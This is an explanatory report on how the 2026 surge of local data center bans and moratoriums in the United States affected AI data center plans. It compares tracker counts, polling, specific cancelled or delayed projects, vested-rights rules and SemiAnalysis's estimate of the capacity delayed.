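# How the 2026 wave of local data center bans affected AI data center plans in the United States

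## What happened in August 2026, and what was it said to threaten?

By the start of August 2026, more than 500 towns, cities and counties in the United States had banned, paused or otherwise restricted new data center construction. They had passed most of these measures since January, while AI companies were counting on a large expansion of data centers to train and run their models. Several news outlets concluded that the measures threatened that expansion.

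### What a data center is, and who approves one

A data center is a large building full of servers and storage equipment, with the power supply, cooling and network links they need. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026) calls data centers the backbone of the internet. *Key Considerations for Data Center Development* (Tyndall, Cowie-Haskell and colleagues, 2026), a Bipartisan Policy Center report, traces them back to server closets in offices and universities. The purpose-built facilities of the early internet rarely used enough electricity to strain an area or attract its residents' attention. Newer chips draw far more power in the same space, and first cloud computing and then AI pushed companies to build the very large facilities the industry calls hyperscale.

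Hyperscalers are the companies that run very large cloud and AI data centers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. A data center's developer, the company that proposes and builds it, may be a hyperscaler or a firm that builds data centers to lease to one. Both measure the size of their projects by electric power rather than floor space. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

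There is no agreed minimum size for a "hyperscale" data center. Maine's legislature set the threshold for its proposed freeze at 20 megawatts, which Mother Jones (2026) described as the level required to train and deploy AI models. A South Dakota bill set it at 50 megawatts, and the Rockefeller Institute of Government lists other state bills with thresholds ranging from 1 to 100 megawatts.

AI companies need many data centers because training a large model uses thousands of chips at once, and answering users' requests takes more chips for as long as people use the model. They also build early because, as a Harvard researcher wrote in Fortune (2026), technology companies stay competitive by having capacity ready before customers ask for it. The same researcher put the number of pending US proposals at over 1,000. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in a study cited by ArcaMax,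 estimated that data centers used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and projected that they would use 6.7% to 12% by 2028.

A data center needs approvals from several offices. The developer starts in private, comparing sites, taking an option on land and talking to the electric utility, typically under confidentiality agreements, according to Tyndall and colleagues. Residents tend to learn of the project when it needs its first public decision, which is usually about zoning. If the town has not zoned the land for data centers, the developer has to ask for a rezoning, a special exception or a special use permit, and then for approval of a site plan, which fixes where buildings, roads and equipment will go. ArentFox Schiff's *Data Centers and Land Use* lists all of these among the local approvals that a proposed Virginia law would have suspended. A building permit follows. State agencies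 issue the air permits for backup generators and gas turbines, and often the water permits too. The utility and the grid operator must also agree to supply the power, which can mean years in the interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for permission to connect.

Local control over the first steps varies widely. Aurora, Illinois, had no zoning category for data centers and for years treated them as warehouses, so staff approved them by right with no public hearing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Data Centers Spread, Cities Fight to Keep Up* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in January that some places where developers have applied have no zoning at all. A state can refuse an air permit, so a Virginia conservationist overstated local power in telling Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026) that only a local government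 can really refuse a project. But the council vote on zoning is the approval that residents can most easily reach, and the wave of 2026 began there.

### How the count passed 500

Several early pauses were in Atlanta's suburbs. In July 2025 DeKalb County adopted a 100-day moratorium, a temporary stop on new applications or approvals, after a developer proposed a campus on about 95 acres. Douglas and Coweta counties had adopted theirs some months earlier. At least 24 jurisdictions in Georgia and 34 in Michigan had enacted pauses by April 2026, according to *Moratorium Nation* (2026), an open survey of such measures. Another list from that month, which Deseret News (2026) cited, had 69 active moratoriums nationwide, most lasting six to twelve months.

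In late June, *What We Learned Mapping 300-Plus Data Center Bans* (2026), from the subscription technology news site The Information, reported that more than 300 cities and counties had temporary or permanent bans in place and more than 75 were weighing one. The count, which made headlines, came from the staff's review of thousands of legal documents and local news reports. The site estimated that the bans covered over 80,000 square miles, about the size of Kansas and a little over 2% of the country's land. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) adds that the list went back to 2023, though local governments had enacted the vast majority of the bans in 2026, mostly in the Midwest and the South.

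Five weeks later the total was over 500. In July alone, more than 150 towns and counties passed a ban or a pause, many in emergency meetings, according to The Information's *Data Center Bans Top 500 as New York, Texas Join Pushback* (2026). Adding those 150 to the earlier 300 gives only 450. The figures are all rounded down, which could explain the gap, but some of the rise may also come from older measures that the site's reporters found only after June.

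Heatmap, a news site covering energy and climate, independently found a similar total and a similar pace of growth in the summer. The Next Web's *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join the pushback* reported that Heatmap had counted more than 530 restrictive local laws in 42 states. Nearly 190 of them had passed since June 1, which leaves about 340 from before then. Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* had recorded just over 60 earlier in the year.

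### Why other trackers found far fewer

Other respectable sources gave totals a tenth as large at the same time. Tyndall and colleagues wrote in July that local governments had enacted 54 moratoriums across the country, and S&P Global (2026) repeated the figure on August 3 as a finding of a report released on July 29. The figure traces to Good Jobs First, a group that monitors public subsidies to companies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) was already citing Good Jobs First for "more than 54" in May, so the figure cannot include any of the summer's measures.

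The National League of Cities, which represents municipal governments, had a newer tracker. It listed 76 local governments that had at least attempted a moratorium or a permanent ban, most of them successfully, and 28 that had passed ordinances on data centers, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds*. The list was not meant to be exhaustive. Researchers at Georgia Tech found almost 40 local governments with some form of moratorium in their state alone, which would be more than half of the League's national total. No central register of local ordinances exists, so the number of moratoriums found depends on how many council minutes someone reads.

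Definitions explain much of the remaining difference between the lists. Journalists use "ban" for almost anything on them, but in the strict sense a ban is a prohibition with no end date. The League found only three, in Marshall County, Indiana; St. Charles, Missouri; and Monterey Park, California. Groton, Connecticut, is harder to classify. It first paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and then permanently prohibited those larger than 12,500. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide for campaigners and officials, calls the Groton measure a ban, but the League does not count it among its three.

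Nearly all the other measures are moratoriums. Montgomery County, Maryland, adopted an 18-month moratorium in the summer of 2026 for facilities that demand 25 megawatts or more. It exempts projects that already have a building permit, and council members said they wanted time for state and county studies before writing permanent rules. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, reported on August 5 that most states had at least one local pause and that officials had mostly designed these to allow time to write standards. The lengths vary widely, from 100 days in DeKalb County to three years in Huron County, Michigan, according to News From The States.

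Headlines can describe a temporary moratorium as a ban. In November, the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its moratorium to June 30, 2027, and Greenwood (2026) reported the vote under the headline *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. Until that date, Edmond will not accept applications for rezoning or building permits for data centers. For a developer who needs to start sooner, such as one with a customer waiting, the moratorium may have the same effect as a ban. Robert Montejo, a lawyer for data center developers, told S&P Global that broad moratoriums can lead developers and investors to shift projects to places with more predictable rules.

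Other measures limit data centers without banning or pausing them outright. Atlanta has excluded data centers from the Beltline Overlay District, a zone around the city's ring of trails and parks, but the measure doesn't cover land outside the district. Some ordinances set minimum distances from houses, noise limits or water rules, and The Next Web notes that developers can design around many of them. Heatmap's list includes any "moratorium or restrictive ordinance", so these measures can appear on it, whereas The Information counts temporary and permanent bans.

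The broadest count comes from GatherGov, a company that follows the meetings and minutes of more than 9,000 cities and counties. Between January and August 2026, it found talk of a moratorium in 1,030 jurisdictions and what it calls concrete action in 632. Concrete action includes staff studies and ordinances that a council member has only introduced, so the 632 cannot be compared with the 500 as a count of rules in force. Other tallies also combine proposed measures with adopted ones. Ortiz (2026), in *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans "passed or proposed" in California since June.

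In October, two months after the total passed 500, Scripps stations were still reporting "nearly 500" communities (ABC 10 News San Diego, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*, 2026). Scripps counted places that had passed a moratorium or a ban, which is narrower than Heatmap's definition and could explain the gap with Heatmap's 530. The Information's definition is about the same as Scripps's, so the gap between their counts more likely comes from a different or older list, or from the lapse of pauses from the winter and spring. Lapses are common. By April, local governments had replaced, rescinded or let lapse 50 of the 222 measures on file in *Moratorium Nation*, which included some against solar farms, wind farms, batteries and cryptocurrency mines. A count of active pauses can therefore stay flat while councils keep passing new ones, so the Scripps figure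 does not mean that the wave had receded.

### What Tom's Hardware concluded from the number

On August 10, the computing news site Tom's Hardware reported The Information's count of local bans, which had jumped from 300 in late June to over 500 in July. The headline, *AI data center bans surge past 500 nationwide*, went on to say that public outrage and bipartisan pushback "threaten big tech expansion plans". The reasoning was that AI firms need new construction to supply the capacity their technology requires, and local politicians were refusing it more and more often.

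According to the article, blocking data centers "isn't a partisan issue". States, towns and counties under both Republican and Democratic control had begun to block projects. The prominent examples were Republican-led Texas and Democratic-led New York, which had both just moved to freeze approvals statewide. The article said that most of the bans were in the Midwest and the South, and that politicians were responding to residents who worried about noise and the load on water and electricity supplies.

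All of that may be right, but the argument for the danger to AI firms is based on the number of bans, with no figures for how many projects had stopped or how many gigawatts would be delayed. It also treats every entry on the list as a refusal to build, when most were pauses, which may not lead to any project being rejected. The Information had been a little more careful, calling the trend "a warning sign" for companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

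Other outlets that picked up the count made stronger claims. Tech Brew's *Data center states are banning data centers* described the growth as exponential, which two totals five weeks apart cannot establish. It also pointed out that the bans are mostly in states that already have data centers, where developers had been choosing to build. That supports the case for a threat more than the total does. The Next Web wrote of a wall that the AI buildout "cannot pay its way over", but later in the article acknowledged that shortages of transformers, chips and labor had already been slowing construction.

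### What residents objected to

The claim about the parties is easier to test because pollsters had asked about local data centers. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported Gallup's first survey on the subject, conducted March 2–18. Gallup asked whether people would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". It found that 71% were opposed, 48% strongly, while 7% were strongly in favor. *Americans do not want AI data centers in their backyards* (AI Nexus Daily, 2026) gives the sample as 1,000 adults. A similar question about a nuclear power plant found 53% opposed.

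The 48% is a share of everyone Gallup asked, not just of the opponents. Majorities in every party group opposed a local data center, but 56% of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39% of Republicans. Opposition was higher in the Midwest (76%) and South (75%) than in the East (68%) and West (63%), which fits the locations of the bans.

In a separate web survey in April, Gallup asked people why they supported or opposed data centers. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use, with 18% mentioning water and 18% energy. Pollution, including noise, was mentioned by 16%. About one in five mentioned traffic, crowding or better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Supporters mostly cited jobs.

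Opposition was lower in a survey that, unlike Gallup's, let respondents stay neutral. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* covers 1,320 adult citizens surveyed between June 16 and July 19, a quarter of whom said they neither supported nor opposed new data centers in their area. Sixty-one percent were opposed, up from 49% in February and March, with opposition at 69% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Over the same months, respondents' expectations of AI barely changed, and heavy AI users opposed a local data center about as often as people who never used AI. So the rise in opposition in the spring and summer was about the data centers themselves, and a better opinion of AI would probably not have reversed it.

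### From ordinances to gigawatts

How much these measures affect a hyperscaler's computing capacity next year depends on whether developers wanted to build in each place on the list, and how much. It also depends on what each measure covers. Montgomery County's pause does not apply to a 20-megawatt facility, or to a larger one that already has its building permit. Denver's moratorium of May 2026 let permitted construction continue, including a contested project by the developer CoreSite, as News From The States reported. A six-month delay to a zoning vote may not hold up a campus that has to wait three years for its grid connection, and a developer who can move to the next county may lose a site without losing much time.

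Many of the measures have no project behind them. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, a newsletter on the political risks to data center projects, observed that local and state governments were increasingly acting before anyone had proposed a specific project. A ban in a town with no proposed project does not yet reduce planned capacity, but it counts the same in the tally as a ban in a rural county considering a gigawatt campus. Tom's Hardware, in *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis had checked project by project and found that the local bans had delayed three, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, compared with 38 gigawatts expected online in 2027.

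## Which projects were cancelled, delayed or moved?

SemiAnalysis counted only projects that the bans themselves had delayed. Several other research groups have counted dozens of projects that were stopped or delayed in 2026 after residents objected, whether or not the town passed a ban.

### How the trackers count

The largest totals come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. It counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), the public summary of its first-quarter report, gives only totals, so it doesn't show how many projects have been permanently stopped and how many are waiting for another hearing. Readers have to buy the full report to see the individual projects.

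Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) counts only cancellations that followed local pushback, not delays. The site's data service finds them in press accounts, public records and project announcements. Relae, a climate company formerly known as Carbon Direct, keeps its own tracker. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) describes Relae's latest quarterly count as projects that stopped because of community opposition. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) adds that Relae sorts them by how they ended.

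RegLayer, a regulatory intelligence company, counts large projects that have fallen through for any reason, including financing problems. The Financial Times reported its figure first, and *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026) then repeated it. The table takes Data Center Watch's second-quarter data from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

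| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Announced value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed by local opposition | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed by local opposition | 45 | $68 billion | TechSpot |
| Heatmap | All of 2025 | Cancelled after opposition | At least 25 | Not given | Heatmap |
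| Heatmap | January–March 2026 | Cancelled after opposition | At least 20 | Over $41.7 billion | Heatmap |
| Heatmap | January–early August 2026 | Cancelled | More than 50 | Not given | The Next Web |
| Relae | July–September 2025 | Stopped by community opposition | 7 | Not given | Johnson |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped by community opposition | 16 | $64 billion | McLaren |
| RegLayer | January–October 2026 | Large projects fallen through, any cause | 47 | Not given | Christian |

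The first quarter is the only period that two of the trackers both cover in full. Data Center Watch counted 75 cancelled or delayed projects, and Heatmap counted 20 cancelled ones. If Heatmap's 20 were all on Data Center Watch's list, about 55 of the 75 would be delays, worth nearly $90 billion of the $130 billion total. The lists are unlikely to overlap exactly, but delays probably make up most of Data Center Watch's total.

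Headlines often omit the distinction. Uko (2026), in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, described the whole second-quarter sum as "blocked". Similarly, Christian says the 47 projects in the RegLayer figure fell through, but The Yeshiva World's *AI BUILDOUT STUMBLES* (2026) describes them as "delayed or canceled", so some may still go ahead.

### Did cancellations rise with the bans?

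Data Center Watch described the first quarter as a structural shift rather than a "cyclical spike", but its count fell by 40% in the second quarter and the dollar value fell by almost half. Organized opposition also grew more slowly. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the number of active groups had risen from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833. Three months later it was 843, according to 金融界's *美国数据中心建设遭遇民间抵制，二季度680亿美元项目受阻* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report on the second-quarter data. Data Center Watch's lead analyst, Miquel Vila, told Bloomberg that new groups were still forming and that opposition had spread to many more places.

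The fall in the second quarter may be partly due to fewer new proposals. According to the same summary, the 45 projects were more than half of all the new large projects that Data Center Watch followed in those months. That high share applies to a list compiled by a group that tracks opposition, not to all proposals pending nationwide.

Heatmap counted 50 cancellations in 2026 by early August, more than three times the monthly rate in 2025. The Next Web reported "over double the 2025 pace", but that figure seems to compare seven months of 2026 with all of 2025.

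Within 2026, though, the pace of cancellations hardly changed. Heatmap found 20 in the first three months, a little under seven a month, and roughly 30 more between April and early August, or about seven a month. Over the same part of the year, its list of restrictive local laws grew more than eightfold. Relae counted 16 cancellations from July through September, when the bans multiplied fastest, which doesn't suggest a jump either, although Relae and Heatmap may classify projects differently. These counts are minimums. The summer's bans could also still lead to more cancellations after September, because a developer can take months to give up on a site.

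Heatmap's review suggested early in the year that developers eventually cancel about 40% of data centers that face sustained local opposition, according to Gizmodo. By August, The Next Web was reporting that roughly 71% of contested proposals had been scrapped in Michigan and 56% in Indiana. Peter Freed, a former director of energy strategy at Meta now at Near Horizon Group, told the site that "the rates are accelerating".

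The cancellation rates cover only projects that people fought, and they can be based on very few cases. Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) reports two fights in New Hampshire, both in Portsmouth and both ending in cancellation. New Hampshire therefore has a cancellation rate of 100%, although it has almost no data centers. The rates also count a small server building the same as a gigawatt campus.

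### Where does the $260 billion come from?

*Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (EconoTimes, November 8, 2026) gives the largest dollar figure for 2026. It reports that local opposition "accompanied" at least $260 billion in cancelled investment during the year. The article names no source for the figure, which doesn't match any of the trackers' totals above.

The $260 billion figure is hard to reconcile with the counts of cancellations. The 20 cancelled projects Heatmap counted in the first quarter averaged about $2.1 billion each. At that average, the 50 or so cancellations by early August would total just over $100 billion, and it would take about 125 to reach $260 billion.

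The $260 billion figure makes more sense as a total for blocked and delayed projects together. Data Center Watch's first two quarters add up to $198 billion, and a third quarter like the second would bring the sum to about $266 billion. If the figure was calculated that way, much of it belongs to projects that could still be built. It may also count some projects twice, since a project that was delayed in the winter and blocked in the spring could appear in both quarters.

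The figure of $260 billion in outright cancellations in ten months of 2026 looks too high next to other estimates. Johnson's article gives Relae's estimate for all projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 as $271 million, which cannot be right because the third quarter of 2026 alone came to $64 billion. If the intended figure was $271 billion, it covers nearly three years. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, put the total for 2025 at 48 projects and $156 billion.

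EconoTimes' wording rightly avoids claiming that opposition caused the cancellations. A project that residents were fighting could have been cancelled because its financing fell through, for example. The article also warns that the total measures investment, not the associated computing capacity.

### Projects with a known history

Few of the projects behind these totals have public records detailed enough to check why they stopped. The table below lists those that do, along with some that have less detailed records. Google is the only hyperscaler in the table. Every dated decision in the table came before the surge of bans in July 2026, and McLaren's report on the third quarter names none of the 16 projects that stopped that quarter.

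| Project | Announced size | What happened | Part played by a local ban | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Grove Technology Park ("Project Jarvis"), near Port St. Lucie, Florida | Up to 1 GW and $13.5 billion | Lost a planning board vote in October 2025; developers withdrew in February 2026 | None reported | Heatmap |
| Proposal in Matthews, North Carolina | Not given | Developers pulled it from the council's agenda in October 2025 | None reported | Fortune |
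| New Hill Digital Campus, Apex, North Carolina | Not given | Withdrawn by mid-March 2026 | The town moved toward a moratorium afterwards | Data Center Watch |
| Project Scott, Archbald, Pennsylvania | Not given | The borough refused it 5–0 in March 2026 | None reported | Data Center Watch |
| Google campus, Hermantown, Minnesota | $2 billion | On hold in January 2026 over its environmental review | None in Hermantown; a neighboring city passed a moratorium in June | Fortune, Data Center Watch |
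| Two proposals in Portsmouth, New Hampshire | Not given | Both cancelled by September 2026 | None reported | Heatmap |
| Campus in Saline, Michigan | $16 billion | Construction began weeks after residents voted against it | None reported | Lichtenberg |

**Project Jarvis** was the largest cancellation that Heatmap found in the first quarter. The developers wanted to put up to a gigawatt of data centers on old farmland. They expected trouble, so they planned self-contained water facilities and agreed to set the 60-foot buildings far enough back that drivers would not see them. The planning board still voted against the project. The developers kept the application open for four more months, then withdrew it after Florida Governor Ron DeSantis proposed state AI regulation. The local vote clearly hurt the project, but the timing suggests that the prospect of state rules helped to end it.

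In **Matthews**, a suburb of Charlotte, the developers took their project off the agenda before the council voted, after Mayor John Higdon told them that they faced unanimous defeat. The tax revenue would have covered half the city's budget. Higdon said that messages from residents ran "999 to one against", and that if the council had approved the project, "every person that voted for it would no longer be in office". A tracker would presumably list this as a developer withdrawal, although the council had in effect already decided against the project.

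In **Apex**, also in North Carolina, the New Hill Digital Campus was withdrawn before the town moved toward its one-year moratorium, Data Center Watch reported. Listing the moratorium alongside the cancelled project could wrongly suggest that the moratorium caused the withdrawal.

The **Hermantown** project, in a suburb of Duluth, has been delayed but not cancelled. In January, the campus, several times the size of the Mall of America, was on hold while opponents challenged the adequacy of the city's environmental review. It is most likely the $2 billion Google data center that Data Center Watch later placed in Hermantown. Hermantown had not banned data centers, but on June 16, Superior, a city just across the border in Wisconsin, responded to Google's proposal with a one-year moratorium. The moratorium didn't affect the Hermantown site, but it made Superior a less likely fallback for Google.

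The largest contested proposal in Michigan, a $16 billion project in **Saline** that is worth more than Jarvis, began construction within weeks of residents voting against it. Most of the state's other contested proposals were cancelled, and its cancellation rate is the highest that The Next Web reported.

### How many did a ban stop?

Relae's third-quarter figures are the best evidence of how many projects the bans stopped. Of the 16 projects, local governments formally denied seven, developers withdrew five, and zoning bans ended four. Towns and counties passed well over 150 bans and pauses in the same three months.

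The seven denied projects would probably have failed even without the moratoriums, because a council that has to approve a rezoning can refuse it under its ordinary powers, as Archbald did. The five withdrawals are harder to classify. Some of the developers may have left early because they expected a moratorium, in which case the count of four is too low. Others may have lacked the votes, as the developers in Matthews did.

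Some moratoriums respond to a particular project. In April 2025, officials in Oldham County, Kentucky, advanced a 150-day pause amid a backlash against the $6 billion Project Lincoln. Other moratoriums are preemptive, such as the 18-month pause that Santa Fe County adopted on June 30. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium on August 3 without having received a proposal, because developers had approached neighboring communities. A week later, Independence County, Arkansas, passed one that lasts through 2031, citing its limited water supply but no specific project. Measures like these may keep developers from applying, and counts of cancellations don't include projects that were never proposed, so the trackers could understate the effect of the bans.

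This evidence doesn't show how often power or money was the deciding factor, because Relae, Heatmap and Data Center Watch all start from projects that met opposition. RegLayer's 47 projects include some affected by other causes, but Christian's account doesn't break them down by cause. It lists high interest rates and shaky bond markets alongside local resistance, and reports that AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed so hard for new sites that they accepted outsized costs and gave less attention to due diligence. Some of these projects might have failed even without local opposition.

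### Did the projects move somewhere else?

The reports don't document a relocation for any project in the table. They describe how each fight ended or where it stood, but not whether the developer found another site or how much time a move added. The lack of documented moves is weak evidence of how often developers relocate, because they often propose projects under code names such as Jarvis or Scott. A developer could propose the same campus two counties away without anyone connecting the two proposals.

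That gap can make the totals overstate how many projects were lost. If a developer loses a site and opens a year later in the next county, the project has been delayed by a year, but a tracker that records only the first site will count it as lost.

### What a dollar total leaves out

Project Jarvis accounted for almost a third of the $41.7 billion in cancelled projects that Heatmap counted between January and March, and for more than a quarter of their 3.5 gigawatts. The other 19 averaged about 130 megawatts, well above the usual thresholds for a hyperscale facility but far below the gigawatt campuses that get the most press coverage. Relae's 16 projects averaged $4 billion, nearly twice Heatmap's average. Opponents may have begun to stop larger projects by the summer, or one or two very large projects may have raised Relae's average.

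Many of the dollar values are also upper limits. Jarvis would have brought in "up to" $13.5 billion, presumably over a full build-out that could have taken years. Developers attach such figures to projects very early. In March, Avaio's Project Hercules in Appomattox County, Virginia, already had a $3 billion value and organized opponents, while Data Center Watch still described the fight as part of the "pre-permitting phase".

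Many such proposals would never have been built anyway. Christian reports that analysts at the research firm Bernstein consider only about 35% of planned facilities feasible, and Freed expected about 10% of current projects to be completed, according to Gizmodo. If the $41.7 billion of proposals that Heatmap counted in the first quarter had a 35% chance of being built, opposition prevented about $15 billion of investment. At 10%, it prevented about $4 billion. The real loss could be higher, since a project that has reached a public hearing is probably more serious than the average proposal, but it is likely to be well below $41.7 billion.

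Duplicate sites inflate the totals further. A company that needs one campus may pursue several locations at once and build at whichever gets permits and power first. If a tenant has three candidate sites, each announced at $5 billion, and local opposition ends two, a tracker would record $10 billion in cancellations even though the tenant still gets its data center, perhaps on schedule. None of the published totals corrects for this, and outsiders would struggle to do so while the tenants' identities remain secret.

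For delayed projects, the dollar value is real, but the damage depends on how long the delay lasts. In Data Center Watch's totals, a $2 billion project that waits six months for a court or council adds as much as a $2 billion project that its developer has abandoned. Estimating how much AI capacity will arrive late requires knowing when each project was due to open, whether it already had power and a tenant, and how long the local measure itself delayed it.

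## How much planned capacity do the local bans hold up?

SemiAnalysis counted 21 gigawatts of data centers in areas with local moratoriums in October 2026. It expected the moratoriums to delay 2.3 gigawatts, or about 11% of that total. The share is low because a project can be inside a restricted area without needing anything that the local government is withholding.

### When a moratorium delays a project

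A moratorium delays a project if it covers the site, it blocks an approval the developer still needs, and the developer needs that approval before the moratorium ends. Otherwise, the developer can keep to the original schedule.

A county's zoning rules usually apply only outside city limits, so a county moratorium may not affect a campus inside a city in that county. Many measures also exclude smaller facilities. Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*, a blog post from a cooling company, lists thresholds of 50 megawatts in Sarasota County, Florida, and 350,000 square feet in Minneapolis. Floor area and power use don't always match, so a compact building full of AI chips can fall below a square-footage threshold and a sprawling building of ordinary servers can fall below a megawatt threshold. Some measures apply to one type of building, such as Cleveland's pause,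 which covers new standalone data centers, according to Data Center Watch.

Some of the measures in the news don't block approvals. On August 10, the city council of Jefferson, Texas, unanimously adopted a resolution that opposed data center development and called for further consideration of its effects on utilities, public safety and the local economy. Such a resolution records the council's position, but the city can still issue permits.

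Edmond, Oklahoma, went further and froze applications for both rezoning and building permits. Developers who already have the right zoning and a building permit can start work there, but those who have only the zoning can't. The moratorium doesn't stop the state from issuing an air permit or the utility from planning a grid connection, so developers still waiting for those can make progress during the pause.

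Most moratoriums are short compared with the years it takes to plan a large campus. They typically last from 45 days to a year, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2026), and a developer who is still negotiating for power may not need a building permit until long after that. Independence County's moratorium, which lasts through 2031, will outlast most developers' schedules, as would a permanent ban.

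Councils can also extend a short moratorium, as Edmond did. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argued that moratoriums work only if officials use the time to gather data and bring legislators, companies and residents together. Officials who haven't finished by the end date have a reason to ask for more time.

After a moratorium ends, the developer still needs approval, often under stricter rules. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* gives the example of Seattle, which is studying the impact of data centers during its moratorium. Aton reported that the variety of new local rules adds time and expense to projects. According to Iceotope, some plans are rejected even with closed-loop cooling and noise limits. The delay may therefore last longer than the moratorium, or the developer may lose the project.

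### Vested rights and exemptions

Developers who already have some of their approvals may be safe from a new moratorium that covers their site. They may have a vested right, which is a legal right to finish a project under the rules in force when the local government approved it or when the developer applied. A council generally can't cancel that right by adopting a moratorium, although developers may have to go to court to prove they have it.

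States differ on when a developer's vested right begins. Most require the developer to have a building permit and to have done substantial work or spent substantial money in good faith while relying on it. Virginia can protect a developer earlier, after a rezoning for a specific use, if the developer then spends heavily on the project. In Washington State, a complete building permit application is generally enough, so Seattle's moratorium shouldn't stop a developer who filed one before it took effect. Buying land or announcing a project usually doesn't create a vested right in any state.

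Many moratoriums also have exemptions. Montgomery County's 18-month moratorium, for example, exempts projects that already have a building permit. A building permit comes late in the process, so the exemption is narrow. A developer with an approved site plan for a 100-megawatt facility but no building permit would have to wait until around the start of 2028, unless state law gave the developer a vested right. If the county had exempted all pending applications, the project could have gone ahead.

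Exemptions for pending applications give developers a reason to file quickly when they hear a moratorium is coming. A council that acts in an emergency meeting leaves them less time to file.

The protection may also cover only part of a campus. A developer with building permits for the first two of five buildings may be able to finish those two but have to wait for the others. Counting the whole campus as either delayed or protected would then be wrong.

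### A 500-megawatt example

Suppose a developer is planning a 500-megawatt campus in a county that adopts a 12-month moratorium on January 1, 2027. Until December 31, the county will not accept applications for rezonings, site plans or building permits.

If the developer of a 500-megawatt project already has every approval, construction can continue throughout 2027 and the moratorium causes no delay. A total of the capacity inside restricted areas would still include all 500 megawatts.

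Now suppose the developer has everything except an approved site plan. It had planned to apply on April 1, 2027, get approval three months later and then build for 18 months. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* (2026) gives 18 months as the median time from clearing land to completion. The campus would have opened in January 2029. Because of the moratorium, the developer has to wait until January 1, 2028, to apply, so the campus opens in October 2029. The delay is nine months rather than twelve because the developer wouldn't have applied in the first three months anyway.

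Small changes to the example make a large difference:

| Situation when the moratorium begins | Opening without it | Opening with it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All approvals in hand | July 2028 | July 2028 | None |
| Site plan missing; developer meant to apply in April 2027 | January 2029 | October 2029 | 9 months |
| The same, but the county extends the moratorium by six months | January 2029 | April 2030 | 15 months |
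| The same 12-month moratorium, but the utility can't supply power until July 2029 | July 2029 | October 2029 | 3 months |
| Site plan missing; developer meant to apply in January 2028 | October 2029 | October 2029 | None |

When the power comes late, the moratorium adds only three months of delay, because the finished buildings would have stood idle for six months even without it. Waiting for power is common. Business Report found that developers were still looking for power for proposed US projects with a combined capacity of roughly 600 gigawatts.

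### What the SemiAnalysis audit found

Applying these tests to real projects requires knowing which approvals each developer has and when it will need the rest. SemiAnalysis already had a database for this kind of work. According to the database's product page, *Datacenter Industry Model*, it tracks more than 5,000 data centers through property records, permits, power use, public-records requests and satellite images.

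The firm first reported in September 2026 that it had found roughly 20 gigawatts inside local restrictions, and estimated that only 1.5 gigawatts, or 7.5%, faced a delay. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) repeated those figures on November 1 and explained that most of the capacity avoided a delay because most of the projects either already had protections or didn't need the affected approval until after the pause expired. The first and last rows of the table in the example above show these two cases.

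On October 17, SemiAnalysis posted newer figures on X, which The Economist had also cited. SemiAnalysis estimated that about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity were in areas with moratoriums and that about 2.3 gigawatts were likely to be delayed. Tom's Hardware reported the next day that the 2.3 gigawatts came from three projects and that most moratoriums "miss the site, the permit, or the timeline".

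The share likely to be delayed therefore rose from 7.5% to 11% in about a month. The October post doesn't explain the increase or name the projects. The three projects average almost 770 megawatts each and the estimate rose by 800 megawatts, so the simplest explanation is that SemiAnalysis added one large project. A council may have adopted or extended a moratorium that affected it, or the analysts may have learned that a project already on their list still lacked a permit.

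If it was one project, the result depends heavily on a few sites. One more project of average size would raise the total to about 3.1 gigawatts, or 15% of the capacity in restricted areas, and one fewer would bring it back to about 1.5 gigawatts.

SemiAnalysis forecast that three projects were likely to be delayed and that the rest of the 21 gigawatts were not likely to be. Tom's Hardware described the delays in its headline as having already happened, writing that the bans "have only delayed" three projects. A council could change the outlook by extending its moratorium next spring. The October post also doesn't specify how long the delays would last, so the 2.3 gigawatts could arrive a few months late or more than a year late.

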